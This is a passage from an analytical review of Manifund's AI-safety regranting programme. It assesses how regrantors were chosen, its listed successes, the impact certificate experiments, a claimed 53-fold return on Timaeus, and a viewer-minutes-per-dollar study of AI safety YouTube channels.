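He then allowed exceptions to all of them. Sometimes a regrantor is right to spend everything on a single grant, and an established organisation may use an extra dollar better than a new one. Most regrants have only one backer. In 2023, several regrantors thought Timaeus and Apollo Research were obviously good but held back, hoping someone else would fund them. Busy people tend to be busy because they are competent and well connected. Chen added that famous regrantors make fundraising easier, which is a reason for Manifund to want them but not evidence that their grants are good.

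The number of backers is probably the least useful of the four. Richardson would have been happier with the Epoch grant if several regrantors had supported it, as they had Timaeus, because that would have shown that several experts agreed. But according to Manifund, Weinberg and Kidd gave to Timaeus because Hubinger had funded and endorsed it, so their judgements were not independent.

In 2025, Manifund wanted regrantors who were not too busy to look for grants and follow up on them. For 2026, it still prefers people with time to spare but thinks that even quite busy people can do well if their day job brings them good opportunities.

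### The 2026 list of successes

To draw up the 2026 list, a member of staff asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank all the regrants in hindsight. Manifund used Claude's top five choices and its eighth, without explaining why it skipped the sixth and seventh. Such a ranking probably favours recipients who later became well known, because the most public evidence exists about them.

Timaeus and ChinaTalk are on the list again, but the Shallow Review is not. The smallest new entry is Becker's $7,200 grant to Rob Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Long had ideas for experiments and contacts at the leading AI companies, but wasn't sure whether to ask them for a desk and access to their models. Becker found this "preposterous" and funded Long for five weeks that would otherwise have gone to job applications. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which has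 raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before its release.

Chen and Abramovitch funded two interpretability projects in July 2023 and judged the people behind them well. They gave $2,500 to the website Neuronpedia and $25,000 to the independent researcher Joseph Bloom. Neuronpedia began as a game but became a set of tools that DeepMind and Anthropic use. Bloom released a widely used software library and now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

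The list also includes WMDP, the grant Hendrycks had cited in his defence a year earlier. The $190,000 went to a PhD student and an undergraduate, who paid consultants to write the questions. *The WMDP Benchmark*, from the Center for AI Safety, presents 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers now use it to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model.

This grant had at least three of Chen's warning signs: it was large, it had one backer, and that backer was busy. Hendrycks's own organisation also released the results. The warning signs therefore don't seem to predict whether a project will succeed. They may still help a donor ask whether the recipient could have found the money elsewhere, which Manifund's short entry on WMDP doesn't address.

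Apollo, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, received the most, $335,000 from Tristan Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch. It has since grown from eight people to about forty. Manifund calls this grant "less exciting" because Apollo already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF, though it estimates a tenfold return. By the standard Chen applied in 2025, the grant looks more like a top-up than an angel investment.

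### The grants that nobody reviewed

Manifund argues that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove the programme's value. The grants on its 2026 list received about $740,000, roughly a quarter of the $3.1 million or so that regrantors gave before the 2025 round. That share is large for six entries chosen from some 200 projects, although Apollo accounts for nearly half of it. The three grants that Richardson judged poor fits received another $550,000. Neither article evaluates the remaining $1.8 million or so in early grants.

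Neither article describes a project that simply failed. Richardson criticised how three projects got their money, but all three recipients were doing respectable work. If most grants achieve little, as hits-based giving assumes, there should be dozens of disappointing ones to learn from. A review of ten grants chosen at random would give donors a better idea of what a typical regrant achieves than a list of favourites does.

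The reviewers also had conflicts of interest. Both articles ask readers for donations. Chen funded one of the 2026 successes, and Weinberg, who is married to Chen, funded another. Manifund deserves some credit, though, for publishing criticism of $550,000 in grants made by regrantors it wanted to keep.

### Becker's budget

Becker's *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* avoids part of this selection problem because it lists all eight of his grants from the 2023 round, which totaled about $51,000. The grants to Long and ChinaTalk made up almost half of that, so the list of successes covers a large part of his funding. However, Manifund's later praise for Becker is one reason to look at his budget, and other regrantors may have done worse.

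Becker had expected his unusually large professional network to help him do well, and admitted he was "pretty wrong" about this. Only one grant came from asking contacts for recommendations, and only the grant to Long relied on private knowledge that Becker would have had anyway. He suspected that good leads come from talking to people in person, which he had rarely done that year. His contacts also weren't used to looking out for projects, and a share of a $50,000 budget was too small for ideas such as persuading a talented person to start an organisation.

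He was happier with his habit of looking for grants that others would miss. Long and two other recipients had not asked anyone for funding until he encouraged them. He also passed over some projects he liked, because better-informed funders could assess them with less effort, and those funders later supported them. He estimated that all this would have taken about 59 hours if he hadn't spent extra time on it for fun.

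In the comments, Chen suggested that most regrantors with $50,000 could make good use of $200,000 to $500,000 a year. Becker agreed that he could, since he had passed up more than $200,000 of larger grants he wanted to make, but he doubted that the others could. More than 30% of Manifund's funding had gone to MATS, Apollo and the Long-Term Future Fund, which he didn't think especially needed regrantors. Another commenter said a matching offer had drawn money to the Long-Term Future Fund, and Becker accepted this.

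Becker felt strongly diminishing returns after about $10,000. He had known from the first day that he wanted to fund Long. After that, he wrote, donors were betting on his taste rather than his private information. He thought the later grants were still worth making, but they are weaker evidence for regranting than the $7,200 grant to Long.

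## Attempts to measure what the grants achieved

Manifund began by scoring its own programs out of ten in its review of 2023, giving 7 to regranting, 7 to impact certificates and 6 to the open call. It also gave a 7 to the group of five regrantors whom the anonymous donor had picked, with budgets of up to about $400,000, and an 8 to the group of eleven whom Manifund had picked, with about $50,000 each.

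Most of the projects were only months old, so the marks mainly reflect how the regrantors behaved. The donor's regrantors were well known and busy, and started only five grants, compared with eleven from the group with smaller budgets. Manifund concluded that $400,000 was too little to make such people spend much time looking for grants. Hubinger, who made nine grants, was the exception. Much of the money remained unspent until the last weeks of the year, when Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave recommended grants totalling more than was left. Manifund had to turn down two grants it would otherwise have approved.

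The open call brought in $95,000 from about 40 donors, but screening its 150 proposals was constant work. Manifund had also hoped that good regrants would persuade people to donate to regrantors' budgets, but most preferred to pick projects themselves.

The marks have no stated scale, so readers can infer little from a 7 except that the staff were fairly pleased. The highest mark went to the regrantors Manifund had chosen. The only outside opinion came from the donor, who judged in September that the grants were somewhat better than expected.

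### Impact certificates

Impact certificates were supposed to make this kind of judgement profitable. For example, a founder who needs $10,000 might offer investors 20% of a project for it, which values the whole project at $50,000. If a funder judges the finished work a year later to be worth $100,000 and pays that as a prize, the investors get $20,000, twice what they put in. If the funder values it at only $10,000, they get $2,000. Investors therefore have a reason to look for good projects early, and the funder pays only for results.

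Manifund's largest test was ACX Grants 2024, a round run for Scott Alexander's blog. According to Manifund (2024), Alexander and his judges gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects. Applicants they turned down could sell certificates, and 12 of them together raised about $50,000 at a combined valuation of about $200,000, so investors bought roughly a quarter of the shares. Five funders, including SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed to consider awarding prizes a year later. Any winnings had to go to charity.

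Few investors came forward, so Manifund recruited 24 people and gave each $500 to invest. The donor Anton Makiievskyi paid for this and gave one of them another $5,000 because he liked their comments. This totaled about $17,000, so up to a third of the investment may have come from his money.

After this round and two smaller ones, Manifund wrote that it still hadn't found a case "where certs led to better funding decisions". ACX Grants was a hard test because the judges had already taken the obviously good projects. A round for projects that helped the prediction market Manifold didn't have this problem. It paid $16,000 to 12 projects, but the best of them had raised nothing from investors, so an ordinary prize would have worked just as well. An essay competition with ChinaTalk attracted no investors. An earlier attempt to sell certificates in entries to an Open Philanthropy essay contest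 was rated 2 out of 10 in the 2023 review, because only five writers took part and none won.

The mechanism was also tiring to run. In the Manifold round, staff valued every project once a month, and fewer staff took part each time. Manifund added an automated trader so that investors could buy and sell at any time, but nobody could bet against a project they didn't already own, and prices ended up too high.

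(The same retrospective supplies a figure missing from the grant records. Manifund planned to give six regrantors about $1.6 million in 2024, which would explain most of the early money that has no known source.)

Chen still considers impact markets the best known way to coordinate philanthropy at scale, though he thinks founders could get many of the same benefits by setting up companies, which can already sell shares. In 2026 he proposed a session on impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Paul Christiano, one of the people who first suggested the idea, but nobody signed up. Chen now accepts that small trials were the wrong way to prove the case, because the rules take too much effort to learn when so little money is at stake. He plans to demonstrate the markets with imaginary money by publishing spreadsheets of what past grants would have earned, and to start by comparing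 funds rather than individual charities.

### A 53-fold return on Timaeus

The first such calculation, in Manifund (2026), estimates what the 2023 regrants would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup. Timaeus is an interpretability group whose founders later helped start Resolution. A commenter addressed the post to "Austin and Carol", so Chen and Ellison probably wrote it together.

Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,200 from regrantors and $455,000 from SFF. In 2026, Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million. About half of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus, but Manifund credited the group with only 20% of the grant, or $32 million, to be conservative. The rest is division and multiplication:

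- $32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53
- $143,200 × 53 ≈ $7.6 million

Manifund pointed out that this is more than the $5.2 million its regrantors had given away in total.

The sums a startup raises in two different years show how much its value grew only if it sells the same fraction of its shares each time, an assumption Manifund stated. If Timaeus had sold 20% of its shares for $599,700, it would have been worth $3 million. If it then sold 20% for $32 million, it would be worth $160 million, or 53 times as much.

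But each new sale also shrinks earlier investors' stakes, and Manifund left this out. If Timaeus had sold 20% in each of its three later rounds (2024, 2025 and 2026), the first investors would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of their original stake. That would reduce the $7.6 million to about $3.9 million. The regrants to Timaeus would pay for the whole programme only if Timaeus sold less than about 12% in each later round.

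As a second check, counting only the guaranteed $108 million of Resolution's grant gives a 36-fold return and a stake worth about $5.2 million, which only just breaks even. With both changes, the return is 18-fold and the stake is worth $2.6 million. That is still a high return, but it does not support the claim that one grant repaid all the others. These alternative figures are not Manifund's. The estimated returns and stake values are also proportional to the 20% credited to Timaeus, which is a guess.

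It's less clear that money raised measures impact at all. People who buy shares in a company expect to profit from them, so the price reflects what they think the company will earn. Coefficient gets no financial return from Resolution. Its $160 million is a budget for future work, which Resolution intends to spend on large amounts of computing and on salaries well above those at most nonprofits. A cheaper plan with the same results would have scored worse, and so would a project that was finished and needed no more money. The WMDP test questions, for example, are widely used, but their makers don't need to raise $32 million.

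The money available for AI safety has grown quickly too, which raises the apparent return on almost any early grant. Timaeus is also an extreme case. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling the award "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The estimate is still decent evidence of the regrantors' taste, because it shows that a well-informed funder thought highly of people they had backed three years earlier.

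It is weaker evidence about the counterfactual effect. An investor earns the same return whether or not somebody else would have bought the shares, but a donor achieves much less by paying for something that would have happened anyway. SFF gave Timaeus three times as much as the regrantors did, and if SFF would have given that money regardless, the regrants only let Timaeus start a few months earlier.

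Manifund argues that an earlier start is valuable in itself. It cites AI 2040, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it automates AI research. In that case, starting a safety project three months sooner could matter a great deal. But the head start from 2023 would have to last until then, and a hiring delay or a shortage of computing power could easily have erased it since.

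No commenter disputed the estimate of 53 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Manifund (2026) also published it. One commenter proposed a simpler way to reward early donors. If a small funder gives $50,000 and a large one later gives $500,000, the project would use $50,000 of the larger grant to repay the small funder. SFF already does something similar for its speculators. The commenter liked that small funders would no longer avoid projects they expected Coefficient to support. Repayment would speed up grants, but it would also reward people for predicting what Coefficient will fund, when regrantors are supposed to find projects it misses.

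Manifund's tenfold estimate for Apollo has the same weakness if it also compares sums raised. Regrantors supplied only about a seventh of Apollo's early money, so any return on their share would be weak evidence of what Apollo would have done without them.

### Viewer-minutes per dollar

The most detailed attempt was *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), which Marcus Abramovitch, one of the regrantors, wrote with Chen. Videos were among the most popular projects on Manifund's site, and Chen wrote in his introduction to Manifund's edition of the study that he wanted better estimates of what such work achieved. He and Abramovitch modelled the study on GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its spreadsheets so that readers can change the assumptions. The study covers ten channels, not all of which Manifund had funded.

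Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. "Audience" is 1 for a random person and higher for people with more influence or relevant talent. "Fidelity" compares a minute of the video with a minute from Robert Miles, the best-known AI safety YouTuber, whose average is set at 1. "Alignment" runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how much the evaluator agrees with the message.

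Abramovitch wrote a script to collect view counts and video lengths from YouTube, and assumed that people watched 33% of each video. He used creators' own data when they sent it to him. He counted unpaid work as a cost, valued at the salary the creator could have earned, and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors.

Before the quality adjustments, the channels compare roughly as follows. Michael Dickens, a commenter, calculated the views per dollar from the study's spreadsheet. The minutes are approximate because they were calculated backwards from his rankings.

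| Channel | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 36 | 340 |
| AI Species | 35 | 330 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 230 |
| Future of Life Institute | 35 | 165 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 135 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 55 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 32 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 28 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 18 |
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok | 217 | 18 |

After the adjustments, Abramovitch estimated that good channels produced around 150 to 300 minutes per dollar. He compared this with paying people the average global wage to watch (10 minutes per dollar), promoting videos through YouTube's advertising (8) and buying a Super Bowl advertisement (also 8, or 24 after adjusting for a mostly American audience). The top channels also did much better than these alternatives on unadjusted minutes, so that result doesn't depend on the quality scores.

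The order of the channels does depend on these scores. Miles's audience scored 12, which raises his figure from 32 minutes per dollar to about 380. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone mentioned Miles first. But Abramovitch had met about 46 of them at Mox, Manifund's own workspace, or at a social event called Taco Tuesday. They are a reasonable sample of people who might work in AI safety but a poor sample of the general public. Chen wanted to include the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose fans include heads of state, but Abramovitch refused because few of Patel's episodes are about safety.

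### What the creators objected to

The study, subtitled *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, drew 59 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, including several from people it ranked. Trazzi, who had a Manifund grant for his TikTok clips, replied that the study had undercounted their viewing time by a factor of ten and that he had spent $8,000, not $24,000. Abramovitch defended the higher cost and raised it to $26,000, because Trazzi had worked unpaid before the grant and leaving that out would reward people for not paying themselves. Trazzi conceded the $26,000. At that cost and with the correct viewing time, the clips earned 160 minutes per dollar instead of 18, which would move them from joint last to about fifth.

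The two also disagreed about quality. Abramovitch had given the clips an overall multiplier of 0.1, while Trazzi argued for 2, then lowered his figure to 1 after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok absorb much. Their disagreement about quality was therefore as large as the error in the data. Abramovitch had already publicly criticised the cost of Trazzi's project, but he denied that this had affected the scores.

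Miles found bigger gaps. Abramovitch had guessed that Miles's videos cost $1 million over ten years, but Miles thought he had received only about $300,000. The study also left out his appearances on Computerphile, a computer science channel, which account for most of his viewing time. Miles calculated that the study had underrated him by a factor of 12 to 15, which would put him first even without the bonus for his audience. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up, and on that basis Miles would be about level with the AI Risk Network. The Future of Life Institute's score is unreliable too, because it combines views from the institute's whole channel with a cost that Trazzi thought covered only its podcast.

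Chen had expected corrections. He and Abramovitch were spending about a quarter of one person's working time on the project, and chose to publish early because "it's good to have some made-up numbers". That is defensible for a first draft, but errors of this size make the original ranking too unreliable for choosing between channels.

Dickens raised a more basic objection, that counting minutes favours long videos. He suspected that the first minute someone watches matters far more than the hundredth. Trazzi's clips come first by a wide margin when ranked by views alone. Abramovitch answered that hardly anyone has changed their life because of a one-minute video, and that the value of extra minutes falls only slightly.

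Advertising prices offer some independent evidence. Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, reported that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short clips than for long videos. People watch long videos for perhaps 10 to 20 times as long, so the price gap fits Abramovitch's assumption fairly well. But Spartz's own 40-minute video earned only $7 per thousand views, compared with $4 for a 10-minute one, which fits Dickens's view better. Ad prices are also limited evidence because advertisers care about whether viewers buy something, which is quite different from whether they change career.

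Several people doubted that viewing time was the right measure. One compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Another commenter, lucia, suggested tracking how views lead to changed opinions and then to actions. Trazzi cited a video by a small channel called Siliconversations that urged people to write to their representatives about AI, which produced more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works mainly through newspapers, surveys its readers and estimates that 22% lastingly change their minds about whether AI could cause human extinction. Both measures are closer to what funders want than viewing time is, and neither looks very expensive to collect.

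The study also covers only channels that survived. A commenter who mentioned applications to the EA Infrastructure Fund pointed out that a funder choosing among new creators has to count those who give up. The host of Doom Debates complained instead that the study underrates young channels, because their early costs pay for viewers who arrive later. Abramovitch left growth out because every creator would argue that their channel was about to grow quickly.

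Later results from AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, illustrate how hard it is to predict a video's performance. The channel had published only one full video when the study came out. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (80,000 Hours, 2025) reports that the team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for that video and got 8.9 million, at a cost of $0.11 per hour watched. The second video cost $0.39 per hour watched. In the study's terms, the channel fell from about 545 minutes per dollar to about 154. Both figures are far better than advertising, but a donor who had used the first to predict the second would have overestimated it by a factor of three and a half.

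Abramovitch had written that the study shouldn't cause large shifts in funding, but Mox used a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to promote a three-month fellowship for 20 video creators. Manifund's *One year of Mox, and fundraising for year 2* (2026) reports that the programme that ran, the Frame Fellowship, had eight creators and lasted eight weeks. The average for established channels is a poor guide to what beginners will achieve, so the fellows' own viewing figures would be a better test of the fellowship.

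Another proposal on Manifund's site is to check the quality scores. Its organisers want to hold small watch parties in Berkeley, record how well people understand and reflect on the videos, and compare the results with experts' ratings. This could replace some of Abramovitch's guesses about fidelity with data. But people who attend a watch party in Berkeley are unusually interested in AI, so the results might not apply to someone who comes across a clip on TikTok.
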